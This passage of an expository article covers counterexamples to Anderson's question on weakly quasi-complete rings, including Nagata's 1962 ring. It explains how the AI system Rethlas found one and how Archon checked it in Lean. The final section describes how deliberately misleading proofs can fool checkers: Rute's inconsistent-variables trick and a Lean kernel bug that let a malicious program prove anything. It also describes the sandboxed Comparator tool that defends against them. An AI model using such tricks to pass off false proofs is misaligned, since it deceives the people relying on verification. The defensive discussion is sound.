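We can also choose the first few elements to add, including the prime element a that generates Q ∩ A, where Q = (x,y)T. If we add x to ℚ first, x stays prime in every later ring. Since x lies in Q ∩ A = aA, it is a unit times a, so we can take a = x. The zero divisors in T/aT then come from two different lines on the cone. If we add y first instead, we get a different counterexample, where we can take a = y and the zero divisors come from a single line counted twice.

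Jensen used this freedom to prove a related theorem, which prescribes the prime ideals of T that contract to some height-one prime of A. In one example, T is the power series ring in x, y, z and a fourth variable, modulo the relation x² = yz. The UFD A contains a unit times x, and (x,y,z) is the largest prime ideal of T that contracts to the ideal of A generated by that element.

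## A second counterexample, from a ring Nagata described in 1962

Rethlas's ring A comes from a transfinite construction, and nobody can list its elements. When Ju and colleagues revised their preprint on 30 May 2026, they added an appendix with a second counterexample that has an explicit description. The web version of GPT-5.4 Pro gave this ring as an answer to Anderson's question. The Japanese algebraist Masayoshi Nagata had described it for another purpose in the appendix of his 1962 book *Local Rings*.

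### Nagata's ring

Let p be a prime number, and let k = F_p(u_1, u_2, u_3, ...) be the field of rational functions in infinitely many variables over the field with p elements. Each function involves only finitely many of the variables. Since p = 0 in k, the middle terms of the binomial expansion of (r + s)^p vanish, so (r + s)^p = r^p + s^p. The p-th powers of elements of k therefore form a subfield k^p, which contains u_1^p but not u_1.

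Nagata's ring is

N = k^p⟦X,Y⟧[k],

the smallest subring of k⟦X,Y⟧ that contains k and every power series with coefficients in k^p. Its elements are finite sums of products cg, with c in k and g in k^p⟦X,Y⟧.

N is the union of the rings L_1⟦X,Y⟧, L_2⟦X,Y⟧, L_3⟦X,Y⟧ and so on, where L_n = k^p(u_1, ..., u_n) is the field of functions in which the variables after u_n occur only as p-th powers. The p^n monomials in u_1, ..., u_n with all exponents below p form a finite basis of L_n over k^p. Any power series over L_n is therefore a sum of p^n series over k^p, each multiplied by one of these monomials, so it is in N. Conversely, an element of N involves only finitely many constants c, and some L_n contains them all, so the element is in L_n⟦X,Y⟧.

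All polynomials over k are in N, but the power series

φ = u_1X + u_2X² + u_3X³ + ...

is not, because for every n its coefficient u_(n+1) lies outside L_n. Its p-th power, φ^p = u_1^pX^p + u_2^pX^(2p) + ..., has coefficients in k^p and so is in N. If k had only finitely many variables u_i, N would be all of k⟦X,Y⟧.

### Why N is Noetherian

GPT-5.4 Pro cites Nagata for the fact that N is a Noetherian local ring with completion k⟦X,Y⟧. We can also prove this with Heitmann's test, which Jensen's construction uses for A.

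An element of N with a nonzero constant term has an inverse with coefficients in the same L_n, so the elements without a constant term form the only maximal ideal. Every power series over k agrees with a polynomial up to terms of degree two or more, which gives the first condition of the test. For the second, suppose that c, f_1, ..., f_r are in N and

c = t_1f_1 + ... + t_rf_r

for some power series t_i over k. We have to find such coefficients in N.

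Choose n so that c and all the f_i have coefficients in L_n. Each element of k is a unique combination, over L_n, of monomials in u_(n+1), u_(n+2), ... with exponents below p. For a power series t over k, let π(t) be the series obtained by keeping, in each coefficient, only the part that belongs to the monomial 1. This operation respects sums and multiplication by power series over L_n, and it leaves c unchanged. Applying it to the equation gives

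c = π(t_1)f_1 + ... + π(t_r)f_r,

and the new coefficients π(t_i) are in N.

N has dimension two, like its completion, and X and Y generate its maximal ideal. A Noetherian local ring is *regular* if the minimum number of generators of its maximal ideal equals its dimension. So N is regular, and Auslander and Buchsbaum proved that every regular local ring is a UFD.

### N is weakly quasi-complete

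Let P be a nonzero prime ideal of k⟦X,Y⟧, and let f be a nonzero element of P. The coefficients of f^p are p-th powers of elements of k, so f^p is in N. It is also in P, and is nonzero because k⟦X,Y⟧ is a domain. So every nonzero prime ideal of the completion has a nonzero contraction, and N is weakly quasi-complete by Farley's criterion.

The prime ideals of N correspond one to one to those of its completion. We can recover a prime ideal P of the completion from its contraction P ∩ N, since a power series f lies in P exactly when f^p lies in P ∩ N. Conversely, if q is a prime ideal of N, the power series whose p-th powers lie in q form a prime ideal that contracts to q. Quasi-completeness is a stronger condition, since it requires every ideal of the completion to have generators in N.

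### A prime element that becomes a p-th power

The ideal that fails this requirement comes from the curve Y = φ(X). Let w = Y − φ. Dividing k⟦X,Y⟧ by w leaves k⟦X⟧, so w is prime there. It is not in N, but its p-th power

a = w^p = Y^p − φ^p

is. GPT-5.4 Pro's main step is to prove that the multiples of w in N are exactly the multiples of a in N:

wk⟦X,Y⟧ ∩ N = aN.

In other words, an element of N that vanishes on the curve must vanish there at least p times.

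Every multiple of a is a multiple of w. For the converse, let F be an element of N that is a multiple of w, and choose n so that F has coefficients in L_n.

1. Since F is a multiple of Y − φ, substituting φ for Y gives F(X,φ(X)) = 0.
2. Weierstrass division, a version of long division for power series, gives F = Ga + b_0 + b_1Y + ... + b_(p−1)Y^(p−1), with G in L_n⟦X,Y⟧ and each b_j in L_n⟦X⟧. Here the division is easy to carry out. Grouping the terms of F by the remainder of the exponent of Y modulo p writes F as a sum of terms Y^j·H_j(X,Y^p). Since Y^p = a + φ^p, each H_j(X,Y^p) differs from b_j = H_j(X,φ^p) by a multiple of a.
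3. Substituting φ for Y makes both F and a vanish, so b_0 + b_1φ + ... + b_(p−1)φ^(p−1) = 0.
4. Let E be the field of Laurent series over L_n, which are power series in X that may also have finitely many negative powers. E does not contain φ, because L_n does not contain u_(n+1). But φ is a root of Z^p − φ^p, which has coefficients in E and equals (Z − φ)^p. The minimal polynomial of φ over E is therefore (Z − φ)^d for some d ≤ p. Its coefficient of Z^(d−1) is −dφ. If d were less than p, we could divide by d, and φ would be in E. So d = p, and φ satisfies no nonzero polynomial equation of lower degree over E.
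5. All the b_j are therefore zero, and F = Ga is a multiple of a in N.

Since aN is the contraction of a prime ideal, a is prime in N, and N/aN is a one-dimensional domain. Its completion is k⟦X,Y⟧/(w^p), in which w is nonzero and nilpotent. By Anderson's one-dimensional criterion, N/aN is not weakly quasi-complete, so N is not quasi-complete. GPT-5.4 Pro's argument does not use this criterion. It shows that the prime ideal generated by w in the completion of N/aN contracts to zero, which directly gives a chain of ideals that violates weak quasi-completeness.

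Anderson's description of quasi-complete rings in terms of their elements makes the end of the proof even shorter. If N were quasi-complete, some unit times w would be in N. Since that product would be a multiple of w that lies in N, it would also be a multiple of w^p, which is impossible.

### The failing chain in N

Let φ_n again be the sum of the terms of φ of degree less than n, and let m be the maximal ideal of N. The ideals

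I_n = (Y − φ_n, X^n)

have the same form as the chain that fails in the localized polynomial ring S. For p = 2, where signs do not matter, the first three are

I_1 = (Y, X), I_2 = (Y + u_1X, X²), I_3 = (Y + u_1X + u_2X², X³).

As in S, an element f lies in I_n exactly when X^n divides f(X,φ(X)). The intersection of the chain therefore consists of the elements that vanish on the curve. In S this intersection is zero because φ is transcendental. In N it is aN, because φ^p is in N. For p = 2, the element that survives in every I_n is

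a = Y² + u_1²X² + u_2²X⁴ + u_3²X⁶ + ... .

**The condition fails for k = 2.** Quasi-completeness would require some I_s to lie in aN + m². Since φ has no constant term, a lies in m^p and so in m², which means aN + m² = m². But Y − φ_s has the linear term Y, so it is not in m².

As in the case of A, the chain has a nonzero intersection, so only its image in N/aN violates the weak condition.

With a single variable X, the same construction gives k^p⟦X⟧[k]. Every nonzero element of this ring is a unit times a power of X, so the ring is a DVR and hence quasi-complete. A counterexample of this type therefore needs at least two variables.

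### Nagata's purpose

Ju and colleagues identify N as example E3.1 in Nagata's appendix. Nagata used it as a step towards a one-dimensional local domain whose integral closure is not a finite module, meaning that no finite set of elements generates it with coefficients in the domain. The integral closure of a domain consists of all fractions of its elements that are roots of monic polynomials over the domain. For the local rings of algebraic curves, the integral closure is a finite module.

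The quotient N/aN has this property. Substituting φ for Y identifies it with a subring of k⟦X⟧, whose elements have the form b_0 + b_1φ + ... + b_(p−1)φ^(p−1) with each b_j in k^p⟦X⟧[k]. For every n, the integral closure contains

(φ − φ_n)/X^n = u_n + u_(n+1)X + u_(n+2)X² + ...,

because the p-th power of this series has coefficients in k^p. If finitely many fractions generated the integral closure, they would have a common denominator, and we could take it to be a power X^m. But for n > m, multiplying by X^m still leaves φ with the coefficient X^(m−n), which is not a power series.

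A one-dimensional local domain has an integral closure of this kind exactly when its completion contains a nonzero element that has a power equal to zero. Such domains also exist in characteristic zero, meaning they contain the integers. The Stacks project's *Local rings with nonreduced completion* presents an example by Ferrand and Raynaud that starts from convergent power series over the complex numbers. By Anderson's one-dimensional criterion, none of these domains is weakly quasi-complete. Any of them would have answered Anderson's question if it were a quotient of a weakly quasi-complete ring, as N/aN is.

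### Comparison with Rethlas's ring

Both proofs use a two-dimensional weakly quasi-complete UFD and take its quotient by a prime element a that is no longer prime in the completion. The two rings have little else in common.

| | Rethlas's ring A | Nagata's ring N |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | 0 | any prime p |
| Completion | C⟦x,y,z⟧/(x² − yz), not a UFD | k⟦X,Y⟧, a UFD |
| Regular | no | yes |
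| Residue field | C, uncountable | k, countable |
| Description | transfinite recursion, using the axiom of choice | explicit |
| Main outside theorem | Jensen's corollary | Nagata's theorem that N is regular with completion k⟦X,Y⟧ |

The two proofs rely on outside theorems that differ greatly in difficulty. Jensen's construction treats uncountably many prime ideals one at a time, whereas in N, taking p-th powers handles all the primes at once, though this argument works only in characteristic p. Rethlas's proof also cites Farley's criterion and Anderson's one-dimensional criterion, while GPT-5.4 Pro proves Farley's criterion and does not use Anderson's.

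Jensen's corollary could not have produced N, because k is countable and k⟦X,Y⟧ is not. The general argument for A doesn't cover N either, because it applies to UFDs whose completions are not UFDs, and the completion of N is a UFD. Every height-one prime of the completion is therefore principal, but one of them is generated by an element w that is not a unit times an element of N.

Combining the two approaches gives a regular counterexample in characteristic zero. The combined construction applies Jensen's method to C⟦X,Y⟧ instead of the cone, and starts by adjoining XY to the rational numbers. XY stays prime in the final ring, although it is a product of two primes in the completion. The final ring has a trivial generic formal fiber, so it is weakly quasi-complete. Its quotient by XY has the completion C⟦X,Y⟧/(XY), which has zero divisors, so the final ring is not quasi-complete. The final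 ring is regular because its completion, C⟦X,Y⟧, is regular.

### The GPT-5.4 Pro run and earlier answers

The first version of the preprint, from 4 April 2026, contains neither GPT-5.4 Pro's answer nor Nagata's ring. Ju and colleagues do not date the run, but they link to the conversation, and the link's identifier appears to begin with a timestamp for 20 May. If so, Rethlas's counterexample had already been public for more than six weeks. They describe the web version of the model as "itself an agentic system" but do not say whether it searched the web. By searching, it could have learned that the conjecture was false, but it would not have found this ring in the April preprint.

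The model had some help from its prompt, since its answer calls the quotient criterion for quasi-completeness "the criterion you quoted". The answer credits the ring to Nagata's appendix. The model contributed the observation that the ring answers Anderson's question, and a proof.

No earlier answer to question 8a seems to have appeared, from a human or another AI system. In a paper dated 29 May, Jiang and colleagues list the question as an open problem that Rethlas resolved, and they give only Rethlas's ring. Ju and colleagues believe that Rethlas's ring is new. Nagata's ring had been in print for 52 years when Anderson's question appeared in 2014, but no one connected the two until 2026.

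## How the AI system found the counterexample

Ju and colleagues report that Rethlas took 45 minutes to find the ring A and write out the proof. Most of the work was a literature search that led from Anderson's question to Jensen's corollary. Once Rethlas had the corollary, the rest of the proof was short.

### The two agents and their search engine

Rethlas consists of two AI agents, one that writes proofs and one that checks them. For Anderson's question, both ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 in the company's agent framework, Codex. If the checking agent finds an error, it returns its objections and the writing agent revises the proof. The run ends when the checking agent accepts a proof.

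Other systems already worked in a similar loop. Google's Aletheia, for example, combines a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Ju and colleagues put more weight on two other parts of Rethlas, a search engine for theorems and a set of written instructions modeled on how mathematicians do research. They call these instructions skills, and the writing agent has seven:

- *Construct toy examples.* When the agent is stuck, it looks for simple cases in which both the assumptions and the conclusion hold, to see how the assumptions take effect.
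- *Construct counterexamples.* When a claim looks fragile, it tries to satisfy the assumptions while violating the conclusion.
- *Search for relevant results.* It looks for theorems and examples, checks that they apply, and reads their proofs for techniques it could reuse.
- *Propose plans.* It breaks the problem into subgoals, usually in several alternative ways.
- *Prove directly.* It tries to prove the subgoals of each plan and records where it gets stuck.
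- *Prove recursively.* If every plan gets stuck, it gives each one to a separate subagent, along with the difficulties that came up in the other plans.
- *Identify key failures.* If the subagents fail too, it looks for what their failures have in common before it makes new plans.

The agent chooses among these skills as it works. It saves its examples, counterexamples and plans in a working memory that it can search later.

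The search engine is called Matlas. The version that Rethlas used covers about 13.6 million definitions, theorems, examples and remarks from papers on the preprint server arXiv. Matlas represents each statement by a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that statements with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts a query into a vector q in the same way and returns the statements whose vectors v have the largest cosine similarity to it,

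q·v / (|q| |v|).

This number is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The query does not have to be true, so a user can enter a theorem that would be useful and get back the closest existing statements. Rethlas has instructions to query Matlas first and then search the web for background and for the references that Matlas's results suggest.

The checking agent reads a proof step by step, looking for gaps. If the proof never uses one of its assumptions, the agent checks whether the assumption is unnecessary or the proof is missing an argument. It also looks up each cited theorem to confirm that it exists, applies to the case at hand, and uses its terms in the same sense as the proof.

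### The 45-minute run

Rethlas first searched for the problem and found the 2014 problem list and Farley's paper. It reformulated the task as a search for a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

Farley had supplied a natural candidate for the quotient, the localized polynomial ring S. Rethlas therefore searched Matlas for a theorem that some weakly quasi-complete local ring has S as a quotient. Matlas had no such theorem, but it returned a 2019 paper by Sarah Fleming, Lena Ji, Susan Loepp and others on the dimensions of formal fibers. Rethlas noted that this line of research might help with the construction.

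It then drafted three plans:

- **Plan A:** Construct a weakly quasi-complete ring R that has S, or another ring known to fail the condition, as its quotient by an ideal whose square is zero.
- **Plan B:** Use control over formal fibers to construct a weakly quasi-complete domain, and divide it by an ideal that is not prime, chosen so that the completion of the quotient has an obvious defect.
- **Plan C:** Combine a ring that fails the condition with a larger ring that satisfies it, either by adding the maximal ideal of the larger ring to the smaller ring or by forming a ring of pairs.

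Neither plan A nor plan C can work with S, but Ju and colleagues write only that the two plans made no clear progress after several attempts.

In plan A, R is a Noetherian local ring with an ideal N such that R/N = S and N² = 0. Every prime ideal of R contains N, and N is prime because S is a domain. So N is the only minimal prime of R and therefore an associated prime, which means that it consists of all elements whose product with some fixed element r is zero. Multiplication by r then gives a copy of S inside R. Multiplying the failing chain I_n = (Y − φ_n, X^n) in S by r gives decreasing ideals rI_n of R with zero intersection. By the Artin–Rees lemma, there is a constant c such that rs can lie in the (k+c)-th power of the maximal ideal of R only if s lies in the k-th power of the maximal ideal of S. If R were weakly quasi-complete, some rI_n would lie in the (2+c)-th power, and I_n would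 lie in (X,Y)², which it does not. So R is not weakly quasi-complete. The ring S[e]/(e²), which showed that Farley's criterion needs a domain, is the case r = e.

Plan C has two versions. Let V be the larger ring and W its maximal ideal.

1. *Adding W to S.* For S to be the quotient of S + W by W, the two must have only zero in common. The variable X is then a unit in V, so for any nonzero w in W, the elements w, w/X, w/X², ... all lie in W. They generate ideals of S + W that grow forever, so S + W is not Noetherian.
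2. *Forming pairs.* The ring consists of the pairs (s,v) in which s and v have the same image in a common quotient of S and V. If some nonzero g in S has image zero, the pairs (gi, 0) with i in I_n form a chain of ideals with zero intersection. Each of these ideals contains (g(Y − φ_n), 0), and a fixed power of the maximal ideal contains none of these elements. So the ring of pairs is not weakly quasi-complete. If there is no such g, the ring of pairs is just V, and the construction has added nothing.

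Plan B was closer to the final proof, but it was vague about the quotient. Neither Farley's criterion nor Anderson's one-dimensional criterion applies when the ideal is not prime, because the quotient is then not a domain.

While working on these plans, Rethlas kept reading about rings and their completions and found Jensen's paper. The paper led to plan D, which uses Jensen's corollary to construct a weakly quasi-complete UFD whose completion has a nonprincipal prime ideal of height one. Rethlas proposed C⟦x,y,z⟧/(x² − yz) as the completion and worked out the remaining details.

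Ju and colleagues credit Matlas with locating Jensen's corollary, but Matlas probably helped only indirectly. It covered arXiv papers, but Rethlas's output cites the corollary by a journal identifier and has "none" in the arXiv field. Rethlas most likely found the corollary by following references in the papers on formal fibers that Matlas had returned. Ju and colleagues have since built a new version of Matlas from 8.51 million statements in published papers and textbooks, which would make such results easier to find directly.

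They also describe the connection to Jensen's work as hard to find without expertise in the area. Part of the difficulty was vocabulary, since someone who knew the term "generic formal fiber" could have searched for it.

The checking agent accepted the proof, although it missed the insufficient reason that Rethlas gave for the independence of x and y modulo M².

### What the task text contained

Ju and colleagues write that they "tasked Rethlas with exploring both possibilities", proving that the two conditions are equivalent or finding a counterexample. But the problem statement in the raw output in their appendix ends with the instruction "Prove that there exists a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete", which suggests that Rethlas was asked only for a counterexample.

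Rethlas might have changed this sentence after it found the answer, but the rest of the statement looks like text that somebody gave it. The statement includes reference numbers from another document's bibliography, and the proof twice relies on facts recorded in "the problem statement itself".

Other evidence suggests that Rethlas was looking for a counterexample from the start. Both versions of the preprint describe the run as starting from "the initial problem stated in Theorem 1", and Theorem 1 states that a counterexample exists. All four plans were for finding a counterexample, and the account of the run mentions no attempt to prove that the conditions are equivalent. Jiang and colleagues print Anderson's problem with the same instruction but phrase the other seven problems in their paper as questions.

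Ju and colleagues may have run Rethlas once in each direction and printed only the successful output. That would fit their description, and at 45 minutes per run it would be a quick way to approach any yes-or-no question. But the people who set the tasks would then have chosen the directions. The printed run shows that Rethlas could find a counterexample when told that one existed, but not that it could decide which answer to look for.

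The task text also contained two of the four outside results that the proof uses. One is the quotient criterion for quasi-completeness, which immediately gives the reformulation through quotients that Ju and colleagues present as a product of the first search. The other is Anderson's criterion for one-dimensional domains, which finishes the proof. Human readers of the 2014 list by Cahen and colleagues also had that criterion.

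Rethlas had to find the remaining two results, Farley's criterion and Jensen's corollary. It also chose the ring C⟦x,y,z⟧/(x² − yz) and found that a nonprincipal prime ideal would produce the bad quotient. Nobody had taken these steps before.

### Further problems in commutative algebra

Rethlas also answered questions other than Anderson's. Jiang and colleagues present its solutions to six problems from the 2014 list and to two questions from a survey by Daniel Erman and Steven Sam.

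| Problem | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4a(i) | Do group rings inherit the finite conductor property from a class of rings called G-GCD rings? | No |
| 4a(ii) | Do they inherit a stronger property, quasi-coherence? | No |
| 8a | Is every weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete? | No |
| 21 | Do the integer-valued polynomials over a domain always form a structure called a biring, compatible with ordinary polynomials? | No |
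| 35 | In an almost GCD domain, does a certain condition on ideals imply a finiteness property called finite t-character? | Yes |
| 37b | Is a three-dimensional UFD constructed by David locally Jaffard, a condition on the dimensions of polynomial rings over its localizations? | Yes |
| Erman–Sam 6.1 | Can modules over one of two particular rings realize every whole-number point on a pure ray of Betti tables in codimension three? | No |
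| Erman–Sam 6.2 | Can modules over a wider family of rings do so in every codimension? | No |

The eight answers needed seven arguments because one counterexample settles both parts of problem 4a. A ring has the finite conductor property if the intersection of any two principal ideals is finitely generated and the annihilator of any element (the set of elements whose product with it is zero) is too. Rethlas started from a UFD by Sarah Glaz, who helped compile the list. In this ring 2 = 0, and for some elements a_1, ..., a_m, no finite set generates all the relations ξ_1a_1 + ... + ξ_ma_m = 0.

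Now take a group with m commuting generators g_1, ..., g_m of order two. Its group ring consists of sums of group elements with coefficients in Glaz's ring. The elements ε_i = g_i + 1 satisfy ε_i² = 0, because g_i² = 1 and 2 = 0. Let f = a_1ε_1 + ... + a_mε_m, and let v_i be the product of all the ε_j except ε_i. Then

f·(ξ_1v_1 + ... + ξ_mv_m) = (ξ_1a_1 + ... + ξ_ma_m)·ε_1ε_2···ε_m.

The left side is zero exactly when the coefficients ξ_i form a relation. The annihilator of f therefore contains a copy of all the relations and is not finitely generated.

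The two questions from Erman and Sam's survey belong to Boij–Söderberg theory, which studies the possible Betti tables of graded modules. A Betti table lists the number and degrees of a module's generators, of the relations among them, of the relations among those relations, and so on. If each stage involves only one degree, the degrees determine the counts up to a common factor. Question 6.1 is whether every set of whole-number counts allowed by this rule comes from a finite-dimensional module over either the polynomial ring k[x,y,z] or a noncommutative analogue, the enveloping algebra of the Heisenberg Lie algebra.

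Rethlas's counterexample has the degrees 0, 6, 20, 21 and the counts 1, 2, 9, 8. Over k[x,y,z], such a module would be the quotient by an ideal with two generators. But two equations in three variables always leave at least a curve of solutions, so the quotient is infinite-dimensional. Over the Heisenberg algebra, the dimensions of the module in each degree would be the coefficients of

(1 − 2t⁶ + 9t²⁰ − 8t²¹) / ((1 − t)²(1 − t²)).

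For a finite-dimensional module this fraction must be a polynomial, so the numerator must be zero at t = −1. But its value there is 1 − 2 + 9 + 8 = 16. Similar arguments apply to the counterexample to question 6.2, which has degrees 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and counts 1, 2, 5, 6, 2.

An algebraist can check this proof in a few minutes, which suggests that some of the questions had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The solution to problem 35 mainly combines published results by Zafrullah. Rethlas likewise found and combined published results to answer Anderson's question.

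Human experts checked all eight solutions, but Jiang and colleagues describe only the solution to Anderson's question as verified in Lean. Four of the paper's six authors also worked on the preprint that introduced Rethlas. Jiang and colleagues thank Shiji Lyu, who is not an author of either paper, for verifying the proof for Anderson's question. They do not report how many problems Rethlas tried and failed to solve, so its success rate cannot be calculated from the eight solutions.

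Mathematicians have also used Rethlas outside this project. *Rethlas Results*, the frenzymath team's online collection of raw outputs, includes two analysis problems posed by Haïm Brezis and lists 11 other papers that Rethlas solved problems for or assisted with. Nine of these papers are in algebraic geometry and related areas, including one that gives a counterexample to a conjecture of Bhatt and Lurie.

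### A problem about algebraic groups

A model's training data may have included an answer, or most of one, to the problems from published lists. Ju and colleagues therefore also report on a problem that, as far as they know, had never appeared in print or online. Brian Conrad, a co-author of *Pseudo-reductive Groups*, told them about it.

Conrad's problem concerns groups of matrices defined by polynomial equations. Two elements g and h of a group are *conjugate* if h = aga⁻¹ for some a in the group. Whether they are conjugate can depend on which numbers are allowed as matrix entries. For example, the rotations of the plane by 90° and −90° are conjugate among complex 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1, but not among real ones. The problem is about *one-parameter subgroups*, which are homomorphisms from the multiplicative group into a connected matrix group G. It asks whether two of them that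 are defined over a field k and conjugate over a larger field K must already be conjugate over k.

Rethlas, this time running on GPT-5.5, proved that one-parameter subgroups of G that are conjugate over K are also conjugate over k. The proof first takes the quotient of G by a normal subgroup that does not affect the answer. It then conjugates each one-parameter subgroup over k to a standard position. Two subgroups that are conjugate over K have the same standard position, so they are conjugate over k.

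Conrad checked the proof carefully. The published version includes corrections from human experts, who changed the definition of the region used for the standard positions and replaced the theorem cited for one step. They also noticed that the proof works for every field extension, although Rethlas had stated it only for algebraic ones.

Ju and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro through the ChatGPT website. It reached the same conclusion, but with a proof they call "completely wrong". It tried to reduce the problem to perfect fields, where it treated the result as known. This required passing from a field E, obtained by adjoining p-th roots to k, back to k. Its proof relied on the claim that a certain cohomology set of a group C is the same over both fields because they have equivalent étale topologies. The same reasoning would show that C has the same elements over E as over k. This is false even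 for the multiplicative group, whose elements over a field are the field's nonzero elements. In a second attempt, Ju and colleagues first gave the model three special cases, but its proof was again incorrect.

This is some evidence that Rethlas's search tools and checking agent improve on a strong model, but it comes from a single problem. GPT-5.4 Pro also succeeded on Anderson's question. Both Pro models ran as agentic systems on the web, so neither case compares Rethlas with a bare model.

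Rethlas also played a less independent role in work on a problem in p-adic Hodge theory that Jiahong Yu suggested. Mathematicians proposed tentative conjectures, and Rethlas proved them, identified unnecessary assumptions and found counterexamples when a key condition was missing.

### Press reports and mathematicians' reactions

News reports focused on the system's autonomy. The Independent's *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026) described the AI as solving the problem and verifying its findings "without any human intervention". Peking University's website carried the same text under the same title (2026). The preprint's phrase, which the article also quotes, is "essentially no human intervention". People chose the problem, supplied the task text with its two criteria, and downloaded paywalled papers for Archon, the system that wrote the Lean proof.

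The Independent reported that the AI "processed decades of mathematical literature". Rethlas searched an index of that literature, and its proof relies on a handful of papers.

There was also confusion about how long the work took. *Chinese AI solves decade-old maths problem in hours, with no human intervention*, a report reposted by DPEX Network, says the solution took "hours", but Rethlas needed less than one hour. The 80 hours given in the preprint is the time Archon took to formalize the proof.

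Headlines about a "solved" conjecture also left readers to guess whether it was true. The full headline of Vozpópuli's *Chinese AI is no longer just answering prompts* went further, calling the problem a barrier "that humans could not clear on their own", although Nagata had published a suitable ring in 1962. The body of the article was more accurate, explaining that the answer was negative and that a counterexample can still be valuable because it shows where a rule breaks down. A German mathematics blog post on ScienceBlogs, *KI findet Gegenbeispiel zu einer mathematischen Vermutung* ("AI finds counterexample to a mathematical conjecture", 2026), made the negative answer clear in its title. The post presented the counterexample as remarkable because a machine had found it.

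The mathematicians whose responses are on record mostly tested the system or used it. Lyu checked the counterexample, Conrad and Yu supplied new problems and evaluated the results, and others used Rethlas in their own papers.

Other AI systems had worked on open problems before Rethlas. Ju and colleagues mention Google's Aletheia, which had tackled four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AxiomProver, which had solved Fel's conjecture on numerical semigroups and formalized the proof.

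## How the proof was checked in Lean

Rethlas's checking agent had accepted the written proof but missed a gap in it. To rule out such gaps, Archon, the Peking University team's second AI system, translated the proof into Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Archon also had to prove the theorems that Rethlas had only cited, including Jensen's corollary.

### What Lean guarantees

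A Lean proof is code that derives a theorem from axioms and earlier theorems. People and AI systems usually write short commands called tactics, which generate this code, and a small program called the kernel then checks it. The Lean Language Reference explains that, because of this check, a bug in a tactic does not make Lean unsound.

Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a community library of more than 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions by over 770 contributors. It already covered local rings, ideals and power series, but not N-subrings or the theory of formal fibers.

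The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what a mathematician intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of its statement as separate questions. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

### The specification

Ju and colleagues put the statement in a separate file of about 30 lines. The file defines quasi-completeness and weak quasi-completeness, then states the theorem that some Noetherian local ring is weakly quasi-complete but not quasi-complete. The word `sorry` takes the place of a proof and makes Lean accept the statement provisionally.

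The definitions are close to the ones on paper once you know the notation:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `A : ℕ → Ideal R` | a sequence of ideals A_0, A_1, A_2, ... of R |
| `Antitone A` | the sequence is decreasing |
| `⨅ n, A n` | the intersection of all the ideals |
| `⊔` | the sum of two ideals |
| `≤` | inclusion |
| `⊥` | the zero ideal |

The Lean definitions allow k = 0 and the ones on paper do not, but they are equivalent because the zeroth power of the maximal ideal is the whole ring.

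Small changes to these lines, such as swapping `∀ k` and `∃ s` in the definition of quasi-completeness, would produce a much easier theorem. After that swap, a single s would have to work for every k. Then A_s would lie in J + m^k for all k, where J is the intersection of the chain, so A_s would equal J and every decreasing chain would have to stabilize. Because the chain (5) ⊃ (25) ⊃ (125) ⊃ ... never stabilizes, the ring Z₍₅₎ would not be quasi-complete and would count as a counterexample to Anderson's question.

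Leaving out the word "Noetherian" would also make the theorem easy to prove. Let S be the localized polynomial ring in X and Y with complex coefficients, and let E be a complex vector space with basis elements e_ij for i, j = 0, 1, 2, .... Multiplication by X lowers i by one and multiplication by Y lowers j by one, with the result being zero if an index would become negative. Polynomials with a nonzero constant term act invertibly on E, so all of S acts on it. Let R be the ring of sums s + e with s in S and e in E, where the product of any two elements of E is zero.

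Every nonzero ideal of R contains e_00. If a nonzero element of the ideal has a nonzero part in S, multiplying it by a suitable e_ij gives a nonzero element of E. Otherwise, it is already in E. Multiplying this element of E by X^iY^j, where e_ij is one of its terms with the largest i + j, leaves a nonzero multiple of e_00. Every chain of nonzero ideals in R therefore has a nonzero intersection, so R is weakly quasi-complete. But the quotient of R by E is S, which is not weakly quasi-complete, so R is not quasi-complete. R is the kind of ring that Rethlas's plan A called for. That plan cannot work with Noetherian rings, but R is not Noetherian.

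Archon had to define completions, formal fibers, unique factorization and N-subrings for the proof. None of these appear in the specification, so a mistake in one of their definitions could not have changed the meaning of the final theorem. A reader only has to trust the specification's two new definitions and Mathlib's versions of basic notions such as "ideal" and "local ring".

### Comparator

The full project has its own copy of the theorem and its definitions. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool that checks whether such a project proves exactly what a trusted specification states. It works in four steps:

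1. It builds the specification and the project in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the project's code from tampering with the check.
2. It compares the two versions of the theorem, along with every definition that the statement depends on. Without this step, a project could define `IsQuasiComplete` so that no ring satisfied it, and its main theorem would still look the same.
3. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that are not on an approved list.
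4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

The approved list for Anderson's problem contains Lean's three standard axioms. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another governs quotients, and the third is the axiom of choice, which the construction of A needs. A `sorry` anywhere in the proof would appear as an extra axiom, so the third step of the check also detects unfinished proofs.

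*Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Rute (2025) described a simple trick, which is to declare inconsistent variables just before a theorem. Contradictory assumptions imply anything, so the theorem has a valid but worthless proof. The specification for Anderson's problem declares variables in only one line, which says that R is a commutative local ring. The two definitions use this line, but the theorem introduces its own ring.

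Even Comparator relies on the kernel, and in July 2026 a serious bug was found there. Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" that Lean accepted of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to prove any statement, even under Comparator. The developers posted a fix one hour after they received a report with a small example, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A later release fixed another bug, which had also affected nanoda, an independent version of the kernel, according to The Lean Language Reference.

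Archon had finished its proof months before these fixes. But exploiting the July bug took a specially constructed program, and nothing suggests that Archon's project contains one. Human experts also checked Rethlas's argument on paper, so the answer to Anderson's question does not depend on the kernel alone.

### How Archon works

Archon starts from a written proof and produces a Lean project with all the definitions and lemmas that the proof needs. The public version, frenzymath's *Archon*, runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6. It goes through three phases:

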